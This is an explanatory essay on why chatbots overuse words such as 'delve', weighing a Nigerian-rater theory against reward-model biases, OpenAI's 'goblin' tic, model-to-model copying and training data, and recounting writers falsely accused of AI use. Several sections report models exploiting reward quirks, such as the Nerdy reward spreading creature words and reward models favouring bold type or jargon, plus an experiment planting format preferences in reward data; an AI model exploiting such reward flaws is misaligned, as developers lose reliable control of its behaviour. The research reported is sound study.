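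Most of the other pairs on the two lists reflect the difference between explanatory and casual prose, so perhaps Llama 3.1 had just become better at writing in a relaxed voice. For the blog post about a trip to Hawaii, Llama 2 chat wrote headings and a numbered list of cultural experiences, while Llama 3.1 Instruct wrote a story that began with stepping off the plane in Honolulu.

Apart from the evidence that young Nigerians use contractions too, Chooi considers the objection that tuning might make any chatbot more formal, whoever rates it. He answers that Llama 3.1 should then have become more formal too, but it became less formal. His reply depends on Meta having tuned both models alike, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes deliberate adjustments to how Llama 3.1 wrote. In the later rounds of tuning, Meta had the model write answers for its own further training, with standing instructions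 about tone, style and formatting. Meta also found the training data too apologetic, and rebalanced the number of examples with phrases such as "I'm sorry". If Meta asked for a friendly tone, that alone could have brought in contractions.

Meta's standards could equally have made Llama 2 more formal. According to *Llama 2*, candidate raters took a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and needed 90 per cent on the first part to continue. Reviewers approved only demonstrations without grammatical or spelling errors, and could edit the style of those that needed small changes. A rater in Lagos or Ohio who had passed a grammar test to get the job might well treat "it is" as a safer choice than "it's".

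### "Delve" in the two models

Chooi also counted word pairs containing "delve" in each model's answers.

| Model | Pairs containing "delve" | All pairs | Per million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 1 | 256,597 | 3.9 |
| Llama 2 chat | 7 | 223,695 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 2 | 243,634 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 12 | 243,718 | 49 |

Tuning made the word more frequent in both models. The combined count rose from 3 to 19 in slightly less text, which is unlikely to be chance, even if his program counted some uses twice. Llama 3.1 Instruct, which supposedly had no Nigerian raters, uses the word more than Llama 2 chat does. If the rater-imprint explanation were right, it should use the word less, unless its other raters shared the habit.

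The theory looks better when the models are compared by growth, since the rate rose eightfold in Llama 2 and sixfold in Llama 3.1. Chooi is tempted to credit Nigerian raters with the larger rise but rightly declines, because the word is so rare in his texts. If Llama 2 base had produced two of these pairs instead of one, its rise would have been fourfold, smaller than Llama 3.1's. Allowing for chance, the rise in Llama 2 could be from about a tenth as large as the rise in Llama 3.1 to about 18 times as large. Chance could also easily produce a difference between 7 and 12, so the counts don't show that Llama 3.1 is more prone to use the word.

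They do show a rise in Llama 3.1 that needs an explanation. A weak preference among raters may have been enough to cause it. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta gives a drift penalty, $\beta$, of 0.1 for the preference training of Llama 3.1. By the formula for the optimum, raters would have had to choose the answer with "delve" about 54.5 per cent of the time to make the word six times as frequent in one round. Raters in many countries could plausibly have done that, and demonstrations could also have contributed.

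A defender of the theory could reply that Meta reused old ratings. In each round of tuning, Meta trained its reward model on all the preference data available at the time, then used the model to select the answers that became new demonstrations. Choices that Nigerians made before March 2024 could therefore still have influenced Llama 3.1. But if those choices influenced both models, the two do not differ in the way that Chooi's design requires, and his result on distances is not evidence for the theory.

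"Delve" could also have reached Llama 3.1 from other chatbots. Its base model learned from text collected up to the end of 2023, by which time people had been posting ChatGPT's answers online for a year. But the base model produced only two of the pairs, so most of the rise came during tuning. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes most of the tuning data as model-generated, so a habit that raters had given to an earlier chatbot could survive long after those raters had left.

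If Llama 3.1 inherited "delve", it should also have inherited the avoidance of contractions, but on Chooi's reading it didn't. Meta may have deliberately relaxed the tone and left "delve" alone, which would reconcile the two findings. Llama 3.1 would then use more contractions because of Meta's decisions about tone rather than the departure of Nigerian raters.

### The raters and the other changes

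The comparison depends on Nigerians having rated Llama 2, which nobody has documented. Meta doesn't name its suppliers in the paper *Llama 2*. Chooi thinks it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI, the owner of Remotasks, and points out that Meta bought 49 per cent of the company in 2025. That was about two years after Llama 2's release, so the purchase is weak evidence about who rated the model. Even if Scale supplied the ratings, the raters could have been in Manila or Texas rather than Nigeria.

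Any Nigerian influence on Llama 2 would also have been diluted. To train the reward model for helpfulness, Meta combined its own helpfulness comparisons with an equal amount of other data, some of it from public collections such as Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Meta selected high-scoring answers only from its 70-billion-parameter model, and also trained the smaller models, including the one Chooi tested, on those answers.

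It is just as uncertain that Llama 3.1 had no Nigerian raters. Meta tuned it in six rounds and collected new comparisons in each. The model was released only 138 days after the closure, so Nigerians could have contributed to the early rounds unless Meta did all six after the closure. Not every Nigerian rater depended on Remotasks, either. Okeke (2026) reports in *Nigeria's AI Training Workers Are Being Locked Out* that Nigerians can't get onto the most valuable platforms but that a few narrow openings remain. That describes 2026, and access may have been better or worse in 2024.

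Meta changed a good deal else between the two models, as its papers show.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the version tested | 13 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| Text for the base model | 2 trillion tokens | About 15 trillion tokens |
| Preference training | Reinforcement learning | DPO |
| Examples of good answers | 27,540 demonstrations written by people, then high-scoring answers from the model | Mostly model-generated |

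Chooi suggests repeating the test with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which is closer in size to the Llama 3.1 model. Size is probably not the main problem, since Reinhart and colleagues found that the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 had much the same style. The base models had equal gaps, which is some reassurance about the text they learned from, but two models can be equally far from both collections and still write differently from each other. The changes in tuning are a more serious problem because they happened at the same stage as the supposed change of raters. Chooi acknowledges that the examples of good answers differed between the models, and his data can't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the raters.

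### A check with other varieties of English

Kenyans lost access to Remotasks when Nigerians did, but Filipinos did not. Chooi therefore proposes measuring the same models against Kenyan and Philippine English. If the closure explains his result, tuning should have moved Llama 2 relatively closer to Kenyan English and Llama 3.1 relatively further from it, and the two models should not differ in this way for Philippine English. He also suggests measuring them against New Zealand English, which few raters are likely to speak.

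This would be a much better test than the original, because a general change in Llama's tone should affect its distance from every variety. If Llama 2 also moved towards New Zealand English, its raters' nationality would be a poor explanation. The texts would also be easier to compare, because all of these collections belong to the International Corpus of English, whose national teams follow a broadly similar plan, whereas Chooi's American sample comes from a different project.

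Even so, the Philippine result might be hard to interpret. If Filipinos took over work that Kenyans and Nigerians had done, the theory predicts that Llama 3.1 moved towards Philippine English, which would be worth testing. The age of the Kenyan collection would also make the comparison less clear.

Nobody appears to have published this check or an independent replication of the original study. Chooi has released his code, and generating the models' answers took about two hours on one rented machine, so repeated runs would cost very little. Tuning identical models with raters from different English-speaking countries would, he says, isolate the raters' effect more cleanly, but it would be far more expensive.

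## Tests of causes other than the raters' English

Researchers and companies have traced several habits of chatbots, and of the reward models used to train them, to causes unrelated to anyone's variety of English. Most of this work concerns formatting, jargon or stray nouns, so it is better evidence about whether such causes can shape chatbots' writing than about why chatbots use "delve".

### The goblins in ChatGPT

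In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of its answers and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The company found the cause only after GPT-5.4, when such mentions became even more common.

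ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities at the time, including one called Nerdy, which was instructed to be a wise and playful mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per answer as the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions could explain some of this. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI compared the rewards for answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, answers with these words scored higher on the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style.

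OpenAI had applied that reward only to answers written under the Nerdy instructions. The words nevertheless became more common without the instructions too, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI also reused its models' answers as demonstrations, and it found many goblins in the demonstrations for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

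OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had that setting, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them in Codex, its programming tool.

OpenAI's account of "goblin" competes directly with the rater-imprint explanation. It attributes the habit to one setting at one company, and no country's English is known for goblin metaphors. OpenAI does not explain how it built the Nerdy reward, so human choices may have shaped it, but any such choices were presumably about playfulness. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's account because they don't have the training records.

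ChatGPT-3.5 had no Nerdy setting, so this cause can't explain "delve". But the case does weaken the intuition that a chatbot overusing an odd word must have learned it from people who use it. Juzek and Ward note that OpenAI acknowledged in a post on 8 April 2024, the day after Graham's remark, that its models overuse certain words. If OpenAI still has the reward model behind ChatGPT-3.5, it could apply the same method to "delve" by scoring pairs of answers with and without the word.

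### How reward models distort raters' choices

The Nerdy reward had a specific purpose, but reward models that learn from general preferences can also pick up habits, and from very little data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) planted a preference for bold type or lists in a reward model to see how many examples it would take. They deleted every answer with the format from a set of preference pairs, then added a few pairs that differed only in the format and marked the formatted answer as better. They tested the reward model on 200 pairs that also differed only in the format.

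| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Reward model chose bold | Reward model chose list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

The full set had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.14 per cent was at most about 100 pairs.

The planted pairs all recorded the same preference, and the researchers had deleted every example that might have contradicted them. The result is therefore weak evidence for the rater-imprint explanation, because it doesn't show that a few Nigerian raters with a firm taste for "delve" could have had the same effect. OpenAI's raters would have seen "delve" in answers that differed in many other ways, and raters who didn't care about the word would have rejected it about as often as they chose it.

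Even without planted pairs, when its training pairs contained no bold type, the reward model chose bold type 57.5 per cent of the time. With 200 test pairs, that is only just outside what chance would produce. If the preference is real, it may have come from Meta's model, because Zhang, Xiong and colleagues built their reward model from a tuned version of Llama 3 that already used a lot of bold type.

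They then used the reward models to train chatbots with DPO. Every chatbot used more bold type and lists than before, including the one whose reward model had seen no planted pairs. The increase was larger when the chatbot kept writing new answers for the reward model to score, as happens in reinforcement learning, than when it learned from one fixed batch. The first round of this repeated training used 20,000 prompts and increased the use of bold type and lists about as much as a fixed batch of 60,000 did.

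Many reward models share some biases but differ on others. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested seven existing models that developers use to compare answers. Six of the seven chose bold type at least 77 per cent of the time, while the rate for emojis ranged from 15 to 97 per cent. Two companies could therefore arrive at the same overused word if their reward models learned from similar data. This weakens the objection that ChatGPT and Llama wouldn't overuse the same words if the cause were an accidental error in a reward model, since such an error shouldn't often recur at another company.

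Jargon resembles "delve" more than bold type does. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers in technical language and then rewrite them again in plain words, so that both versions were GPT-4o rewrites. In an example about exercise, the plain answer has "healthy blood pressure" and the technical one has "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people from the United States or Britain chose between the versions in each pair, and so did four open reward models.

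The human majority picked the jargon in 20.9 per cent of pairs, and the reward models picked it in 47.5 per cent. The reward models had no overall preference for jargon, but they rejected it much less often than the human majority did. They disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, and unrelated choices would have produced disagreement on about 49 per cent, so the reward models' choices on jargon did not predict what these people liked.

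To find out where the difference came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time. This slight preference could be partly due to chance, but it is the opposite of what people preferred in the test, where they rejected the jargon in about four pairs out of five.

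Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that jargon was more noticeable in the test because it was the only difference between the answers. In ordinary answers, jargon often comes with other features, and a technical answer may also be more precise or complete. A reward model is trained on which answer won but not on why, so it can learn to reward jargon that the raters only tolerated. Shapira and colleagues raised this possibility in theory, and here it appears in real preference data.

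The training data came from several collections, one of which used about 1,000 raters in the United States, according to *HelpSteer2* (2024). The 54.4 per cent figure covers all the collections together, so it isn't clear how much of the leaning came from American raters, though some of the reward models' training data certainly did.

Reward-model error thus only partly competes with the rater-imprint explanation. If a reward model exaggerates a preference the raters really had, it amplifies what they supplied. But it may instead reward a word such as "delve" because the word happened to appear in good answers. The raters' own English is then irrelevant, because they might have rejected the word if it had been the only difference between two answers. The same data could produce this error whether the raters were in Lagos or Ohio.

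A developer who notices such a bias can often remove it. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the reward models 750 extra pairs in which a jargon-filled answer lost, plus 250 ordinary pairs, and the share of pairs in which they chose jargon fell by about 26 percentage points. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained a reward model to score formatting separately from quality and then ignored the formatting score. This cut how often it chose bold type from 89 to 50.5 per cent, and lists from 92.5 to 53 per cent, with little loss in its ability to judge answers. If companies make such corrections, a chatbot can lose a habit even when its raters stay the same, which makes it even harder to compare models from before and after the Remotasks closure.

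### A taste for familiar wording

People tend to like what they have met before, and they find easily read statements more believable. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters bring this tendency to their work and reward the more conventional of two equally good answers. They call it typicality bias, and they write the reward as

$$\text{reward} = \text{usefulness} + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) + \text{noise}$$

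Usefulness is how well answer $y$ serves the prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that a base model gives that answer. If $\alpha$ is above zero, raters reward text for being predictable.

To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers used HelpSteer, a public collection in which raters score each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 when they measured predictability with Llama 3.1's largest base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5's base model, each with a margin of 0.07. Some of $\alpha$ may reflect raters rewarding quality, however, because equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or relevance, and clear, relevant answers are usually more predictable.

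About 200 people based in the United States rated these answers, according to *HelpSteer* (2023), so the bias doesn't depend on outsourcing to Africa or Asia. Scale AI recruited them and the 1,000 Americans for HelpSteer2. Chooi's argument that Nigerians rated Llama 2 relies partly on the fact that Meta probably used Scale, but Scale evidently sometimes recruits raters in the United States.

Combined with the formula for the optimum of preference training, the bias changes the probabilities of equally good answers in a simple way:

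$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Because $\gamma$ is greater than 1, likely answers become more likely and unlikely ones less so. If a base model uses one wording 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, a $\gamma$ of 2 changes the split to 69 and 31, and a $\gamma$ of 5 changes it to 88 and 12.

It is unclear how large $\gamma$ is in practice. An $\alpha$ of 0.57 and a $\beta$ of 0.1 give a $\gamma$ of 6.7, a drastic narrowing. But Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, the equivalent $\alpha$ is a hundredth as large, which makes $\gamma$ about 1.06. Even with a $\beta$ of 0.02, $\gamma$ is only about 1.3. The narrowing could still add up over a long answer,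 but it would hardly affect the choice between two wordings.

A bigger problem is that typicality bias should usually make rare words such as "delve" rarer. Suppose a base model writes "examines" 99 times for every "delves into". A $\gamma$ of 2 would raise that to 9,801 times. This would not apply where the rare word was already the most likely choice, perhaps in the opening sentence of a summary. Even there, a word that the model chose 20 per cent of the time can become at most five times as frequent. Typicality bias better explains why chatbots begin so many answers in the same way than why they use words that people rarely write.

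A general human liking for the familiar could also work together with the rater-imprint explanation. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured what is typical for a base model, but what feels familiar to a rater depends on what that rater has read. If Nigerians meet "delve" more often than Americans do, this liking would lead them to pick answers containing it more often. Researchers could test this by having Nigerians and Americans rate the same answers, then checking whether the Nigerians' choices fit the word frequencies of Nigerian text better than the Americans' choices do.

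Raters seldom give style as a reason for their choices. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a language model sorted raters' written reasons and found stylistic factors in only 5.9 per cent of them. But the raters had instructions to focus on substance, and people can't report liking a word they didn't notice.

If raters' taste for the familiar narrows a chatbot's writing, the narrowing should appear in preference training. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, looked for this narrowing in two open models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr. They had each version of each model write 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, then used an unrelated base model to measure how surprising the next word was on average. The table shows how much less surprising the stories were than those by the same model's base version.

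| Model | After demonstrations | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Zephyr | 24.9% | 24.0% |

The models' writing became more predictable when they learned from demonstrations, and preference training, which came later, didn't make it any more predictable. So choices between answers can't have caused the change. This isn't a full test of the theory, because GPT-4 rather than people labelled Zephyr's preference pairs.

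Studies that used other measures found different results. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which training on demonstrations preserved the variety of a model's answers and DPO reduced it. After DPO, between 40 and 79 per cent of the questions in one test got only one kind of answer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on examples can leave a model less or more varied than the text it imitates, depending on the model and the data. Because Nik Khah and Bahreini measured predictability and Liu measured meaning, the findings don't strictly contradict each other, but they give little support to the idea that one human bias narrows all chatbots in the same way.

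### Words that pass from one model to another

OpenAI's goblins spread through text that its own models had written. Habits can also spread between companies when a developer trains a model on the output of another company's chatbot. Detecting this requires recognising a chatbot's style. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots had written an answer: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. It was right 97.1 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing.

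The classifier's accuracy hardly fell when the researchers shuffled the words of each answer, so much of what distinguishes a chatbot's writing is which words it uses and how often. Sun and colleagues report that a model trained on another model's text can inherit many of these traits. This supports the idea that "delve" could have reached a chatbot whose developer never employed anyone who liked the word.

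Chatbots could often copy one another and still be easy to tell apart. A classifier needs only a few distinctive habits, and two chatbots that share "delve" could differ in a hundred other words. A character's name, such as "Elara", might be enough to identify the chatbot behind some stories. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* lists "Elara" as a favourite of Gemma, Google's family of open models, while other models favour "Elias". A shared workforce wouldn't explain why the names differ between models, and no variety of English seems likely to explain either name.

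Some of the differences in style between models are present before tuning, when raters haven't yet seen any answers. Sun and colleagues could identify which of four open base models had produced a text 87.3 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. For the tuned versions, the figure was 96.3 per cent. The two tests used different prompts, so the gap between these figures doesn't measure the effect of tuning.

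A chatbot can also influence another by rating the answers in its training data, though this seems to transmit less. In the pairs from Zhang, Xiong and colleagues that differed only in format, GPT-4 Turbo chose the answer with emojis 87 per cent of the time and the one with bold type 90 per cent. Zephyr learned from GPT-4's choices, yet the preferences implied by its training favoured emojis only 27 per cent of the time and bold type 38 per cent. The researchers suggest this is because GPT-4 had graded the answers in Zephyr's training data on specific qualities such as truthfulness, which left less room for formatting to affect the grades.

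Tuning also did little to make models favour predictable writing when they acted as judges. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked each version of OLMo 2 and Zephyr which of two stories was better. They estimate that training raised the chance of choosing the more predictable story by at most about 2.7 percentage points on an average pair. A new model may therefore pick up fewer of an automated grader's writing habits from the grader's choices than from imitating text the grader wrote.

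Copying from another model is an alternative to the rater-imprint explanation only for the model that copied, since the first model must have acquired the habit some other way. Ten chatbots that overuse the same word are therefore not ten independent pieces of evidence for any theory of where the word came from.

### A search of text like the training text

All of these causes operate after a model has learned to predict text. Juzek and Ward also considered whether the overused words were already common in the model's training text. OpenAI hasn't published ChatGPT's, so they searched four collections that resemble parts of it: abstracts on arXiv since 1986, news and transcripts since 2005, PubMed abstracts, and Wikipedia with its discussion pages.

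ChatGPT-3.5 used the 21 words far more often in its abstracts than people did in any of the four collections. Its rate for the forms of "delve" counted earlier ranged from about 27 times the human rate in arXiv to about 140 times the rate in PubMed. Juzek and Ward conclude that the words were probably not overrepresented in the training text.

The four collections are largely edited, informative prose. Language models are also trained on sales copy, self-help books and student essays, where "delve" may be more common. But such text could account for the whole excess only if it used the word implausibly often. If it made up a tenth of the training data and the rest used "delve" at the rate of the news, it would have to use the word about once every 490 words, or roughly once a page, to bring the average up to ChatGPT's rate.

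Average word frequencies in whole collections may be the wrong comparison, because a model continues a text the way similar texts continue. If asked for a scientific abstract, it should write like other abstracts, in which "delve" is rare. But a request is also an assignment, and writing done to order, such as model essays for students, may have its own vocabulary. Counting words in whole collections can't reveal a link between a kind of request and a word.

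In a more direct check against the base model, Llama 3.2 overused "underscore" only after tuning. The training text could in principle explain the excess without the raters' influence, but the evidence is against it as the main cause.

Despite their negative result, Juzek and Ward still suspect that training data affect which words chatbots favour. The data could set a word's initial frequency, which raters' choices then multiply. For an open model such as OLMo, researchers could count how often "delve" follows a request for an essay or a summary in the training data.

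## Writers who are mistaken for chatbots

Some people learned that their English resembles a chatbot's when a reader accused them of using one. Their accounts often come up in the argument over raters, although several of the best-known cases involve writers from countries that are not part of Hern's theory.

### A Kenyan education

Marcus Olang' spent days on a proposal, then was asked to rewrite it "with a more human touch" because it sounded a little like ChatGPT. In his essay *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT. ChatGPT Writes Like Me.*, he accepts the likeness but disputes where it comes from. People trying to spot machine prose look for "furthermore" and "moreover", for "not only X, but also Y", and for points arranged in threes. He says all of these are normal in a Kenyan classroom or office.

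Olang' traces them to the English composition paper in the Kenya Certificate of Primary Education, the examination at the end of primary school. Pupils had 40 minutes, and their mark could decide which secondary school they went to. Teachers spent at least three years preparing them for it. A good composition opened with a proverb or a forceful statement, and clever pupils returned to it at the end. Pupils had to give each paragraph a strong topic sentence and avoid sentence fragments. They filled exercise books with "wow words" so that they could write that a character "ambled nonchalantly" rather than walked. Teachers read aloud the best compositions from earlier years, which Olang' calls "our training data".

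Examiners applied a standard that predated the examination. Olang' describes it as the English of the colonial administrator, the missionary and the headmaster. After independence, this English became the language of opportunity and a marker of class, so schools kept teaching it with little change. Olang' argues that language models, trained on books, academic papers and legal documents, learned to associate authority with the same kind of prose.

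This is the shared-schooling explanation. Olang' never mentions raters or "delve", though his title could be read as a summary of Hern's theory. His examples are mostly linking words and sentence patterns, not the stylistic verbs that Juzek and Ward counted.

The essay is good evidence of what Kenyan teachers rewarded, as Olang' remembers it. It doesn't compare Kenyan compositions with those of American pupils, who also learn to write topic sentences and conclusions. It also doesn't discuss tuning, although base models write more like ordinary people than tuned models do. Olang' attributes the formal manner to the machine's "quest to sound authoritative", but doesn't explain who or what rewarded sounding authoritative.

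### Two prizes in 2026

On 12 May 2026 the literary magazine *Granta* published the five regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Readers soon objected that "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, sounded as if a chatbot had written it. As The Indian Express reported in *Jamir Nazir’s AI-suspected story ‘The Serpent in the Grove’* (2026), the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick ran it through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and announced that a wholly AI-generated story had won. Pangram also classified a story by John Edward DeMicoli of Malta as wholly AI-generated and one by Sharon Aruparayil of India as partly so. *Granta*'s publisher, Sigrid Rausing, gave Nazir's story to the chatbot Claude, which answered that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". The error rate of such chatbot judgments is unknown.

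Aruparayil and Nazir denied the allegations. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, said the winners had personally stated that they used no AI (KBC's *Commonwealth-winning short story faces allegations of being written by AI*). Nazir said a chronic health condition makes it difficult to spend long at a desk, so he dictates to his phone and edits lightly afterwards. In a video the Foundation released, he described six or seven drafts. He said he could see only a few lines at a time on the screen, so he finished each phrase before starting the next (LiFO's *Το διήγημα που κατηγορήθηκε ότι γράφτηκε από AI* relays this from the *Guardian*).

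The Foundation then carried out an internal review, speaking to all five regional winners and looking at their drafts, notes and time-stamped files. On 22 June it said it was satisfied that none of them had used AI to write the stories, and on 30 June it named Nazir the overall winner. Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) also reports both decisions. *Granta* has stopped publishing the prize's winners. Neither the detector's scores nor the Foundation's decision directly proves how Nazir composed his sentences.

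The dispute is little evidence that African English in particular sounds like a chatbot. Pangram flagged stories from the Caribbean, Asian, and Canadian and European regions, but not the African winner. Still, some of the features that critics complained about are on Olang's list. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) mentions the "not this, but that" construction and counts about 28 dashes in 3,385 words. Other critics pointed to groups of three.

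Human and chatbot fiction may also resemble each other because both follow the same conventions. The critic Lina Abushouk, quoted in Global Voices, argues that a chatbot asked for literary fiction about the Caribbean produces the most probable version of it, heavy with landscape, labour and poverty. She thinks this formula was already so settled that a machine could reproduce it convincingly. A human writer who had studied earlier prizewinners could write much the same story. The charge is common enough to be the subject of Kejera's essay *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (2026).

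A second prize soon faced a similar accusation. In October an article in *The Atlantic* alleged that "The Blue Fighter", the story by Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza that had won the Caine Prize for African Writing, might be the work of generative AI. The prize's trustees interviewed the author, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and had an independent forensic investigator analyse the files. According to a statement on the Caine Prize's *Press* page, the story went through four drafts and up to 27 hours of writing and editing between April and June 2025. The trustees found no evidence of generative AI and confirmed the award on 11 November.

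### Falade's withdrawn novel

Jerry Falade is a doctoral student at Southern Methodist University in Dallas who earned his first degree in Nigeria. In July 2026, 14 American publishers bid for his crime novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*. Minotaur Books, part of Macmillan, reportedly offered more than $2 million, but his agents withdrew the book at the end of the month.

KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026) describes the book's withdrawal as a lost deal. Solym (2026), in *Scandale et soupçons d'IA*, is more cautious, because it isn't clear that all the contracts had been signed. Macmillan has said only that it took part in the auction and that the agent withdrew the book.

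The agent, Marc Gerald, says that an editor raised the possibility of AI use while publishers were still considering the manuscript. The agency questioned Falade and at first believed him. Gerald says that parts of Falade's story no longer matched in a further conversation on 29 July, and that the agency used no detection software. The agency told publishers in an email, quoted in Substack's *An author’s $2 million book deal was pulled over suspected AI use*, that it could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved from origin to completion".

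Reporter.gr's *Συγγραφέας κινδυνεύει να χάσει συμφωνία $2 εκατ* reports that Falade told the *Wall Street Journal* he had used AI for research and not to write the book. He said he ran an open model on his own device and asked it, for example, what chemical would dissolve a body and what the most American word for "wardrobe" was. The tool doesn't keep an extensive history, so it is hard to check his account against its records. He has also posted messages about the book from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They support his claim that the idea was his, but they don't show how he wrote the final manuscript.

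Solym points out that nobody has published the suspect passages, the sequence of drafts or the answers that supposedly changed. So outsiders can't tell whether the first editor reacted to Nigerian writing habits or to something else. The Pan African Review's *AI Learned from Human Writers. Now Human Writers Are on Trial* connects the case with British-style schooling, and says a Nigerian in America may still write "whilst", or "kindly" for "please". That is a reasonable general point, but nobody can apply it to Falade's novel without the passages. His question about "wardrobe" even suggests he was trying to remove such habits.

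Falade himself blames racial bias. He says that three Black authors won major deals in 2026 and that suspicions about AI disrupted all three deals. Solym finds no public evidence that settles whether race influenced the decisions. Such bias wouldn't depend on Nigerian English, since an editor can distrust a Black writer whose prose is entirely American.

Writers from North America have also come under suspicion. Hachette withdrew *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by the American writer Mia Ballard, after Pangram's founder said that 78 per cent of it appeared to be AI-generated (Rowe, in *'Femgore' horror novel pulled from shelves*). Ballard denies using AI and says an acquaintance who edited the manuscript may have done so. In November, The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reported a similar denial from Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, who was born and brought up in Canada.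 In a letter that Schmidt reprints, her agent acknowledged that Mertens had supplied eleven drafts and a notebook of plans, but said significant doubt remained. The suspicion therefore isn't confined to countries with raters. It isn't clear from these cases whether it falls more often on Nigerians, because nobody has counted how many manuscripts from each group editors accept without question.

### What detectors measure

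Olang' blames detectors as well as readers. As he understands them, many detectors measure perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is, and burstiness, or how much its sentences vary in length and structure. Machine prose tends to score low on both. If a language model gives the $i$-th word of a text the probability $p_i$, given the words before it, the perplexity of $N$ words is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

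He argues that Kenyan pupils learned to write with low perplexity and low burstiness. This is plausible for sentence structure, because his teachers wanted balance and a smooth flow. But the "wow words" should raise perplexity. Suppose a pupil replaces one word in 20 with a grander one, and the model gives each plain word a probability of 10 per cent and its replacement 1 per cent. If nothing else changes, perplexity rises by about 12 per cent, and the composition looks more human. The result could differ if the detector used a tuned model that gave grand words higher probabilities.

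The best-known evidence of bias comes from a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues tested seven widely used detectors. According to the Pan African Review, the detectors repeatedly labelled essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated and did better with essays by native speakers. The researchers warned that detectors could penalise people whose language is less varied or more predictable. That description fits a learner with a limited vocabulary better than a Kenyan pupil with an exercise book full of synonyms. "Non-native" is also a broad category, and a Nigerian lawyer who has used English since primary school may write nothing like someone preparing for a language test. The study is good evidence about the detectors of 2023, but newer ones may behave differently.

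In 2024 the detector ZeroGPT rated the Declaration of Independence as 97.93 per cent AI-generated. This is weak evidence that ZeroGPT misjudges old-fashioned formal English, because the Declaration is so widely copied that a language model can probably predict much of it from memory. Any detector based on perplexity would then misjudge it.

By contrast, the Nigerian journalist Damilola Ayeni describes running some of his best work from before AI through several detectors in *AI Writes. I Bleed* (2025), an essay that Túbọ̀sún posted on the site OlongoAfrica. ZeroGPT rated the work 100 per cent human. It gave the same rating to the opening of a research paper and to the stiffest parts of his early writing, which he had expected it to flag. He concludes that detectors react to lifeless prose. Results from one writer's selection of his own work can't establish that, but they show that formal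 Nigerian writing doesn't automatically trigger a detector.

The Commonwealth dispute led to a somewhat larger test. ABP Live's *The Story That May Have Been Written By ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, at *The Atlantic*'s request, a Pangram researcher checked 75 regional winners, five for each year since 2012, and that Pangram flagged none from before 2025. The 55 winners from 2012 to 2022 all predate ChatGPT, so any flag among them would almost certainly have been a mistake.

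Fifty-five correct results leave much uncertainty about the detector's error rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 5.3 per cent of such stories would still have a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 55. Only 11 of them were winners for Africa, and a detector that wrongly flagged about 24 per cent of such winners would have the same chance of flagging none of those. Pangram also tested its own product on published stories, some of which it might already have used as examples of human writing. Results on prizewinning fiction are also weak evidence of how the detector would perform on office emails or student essays.

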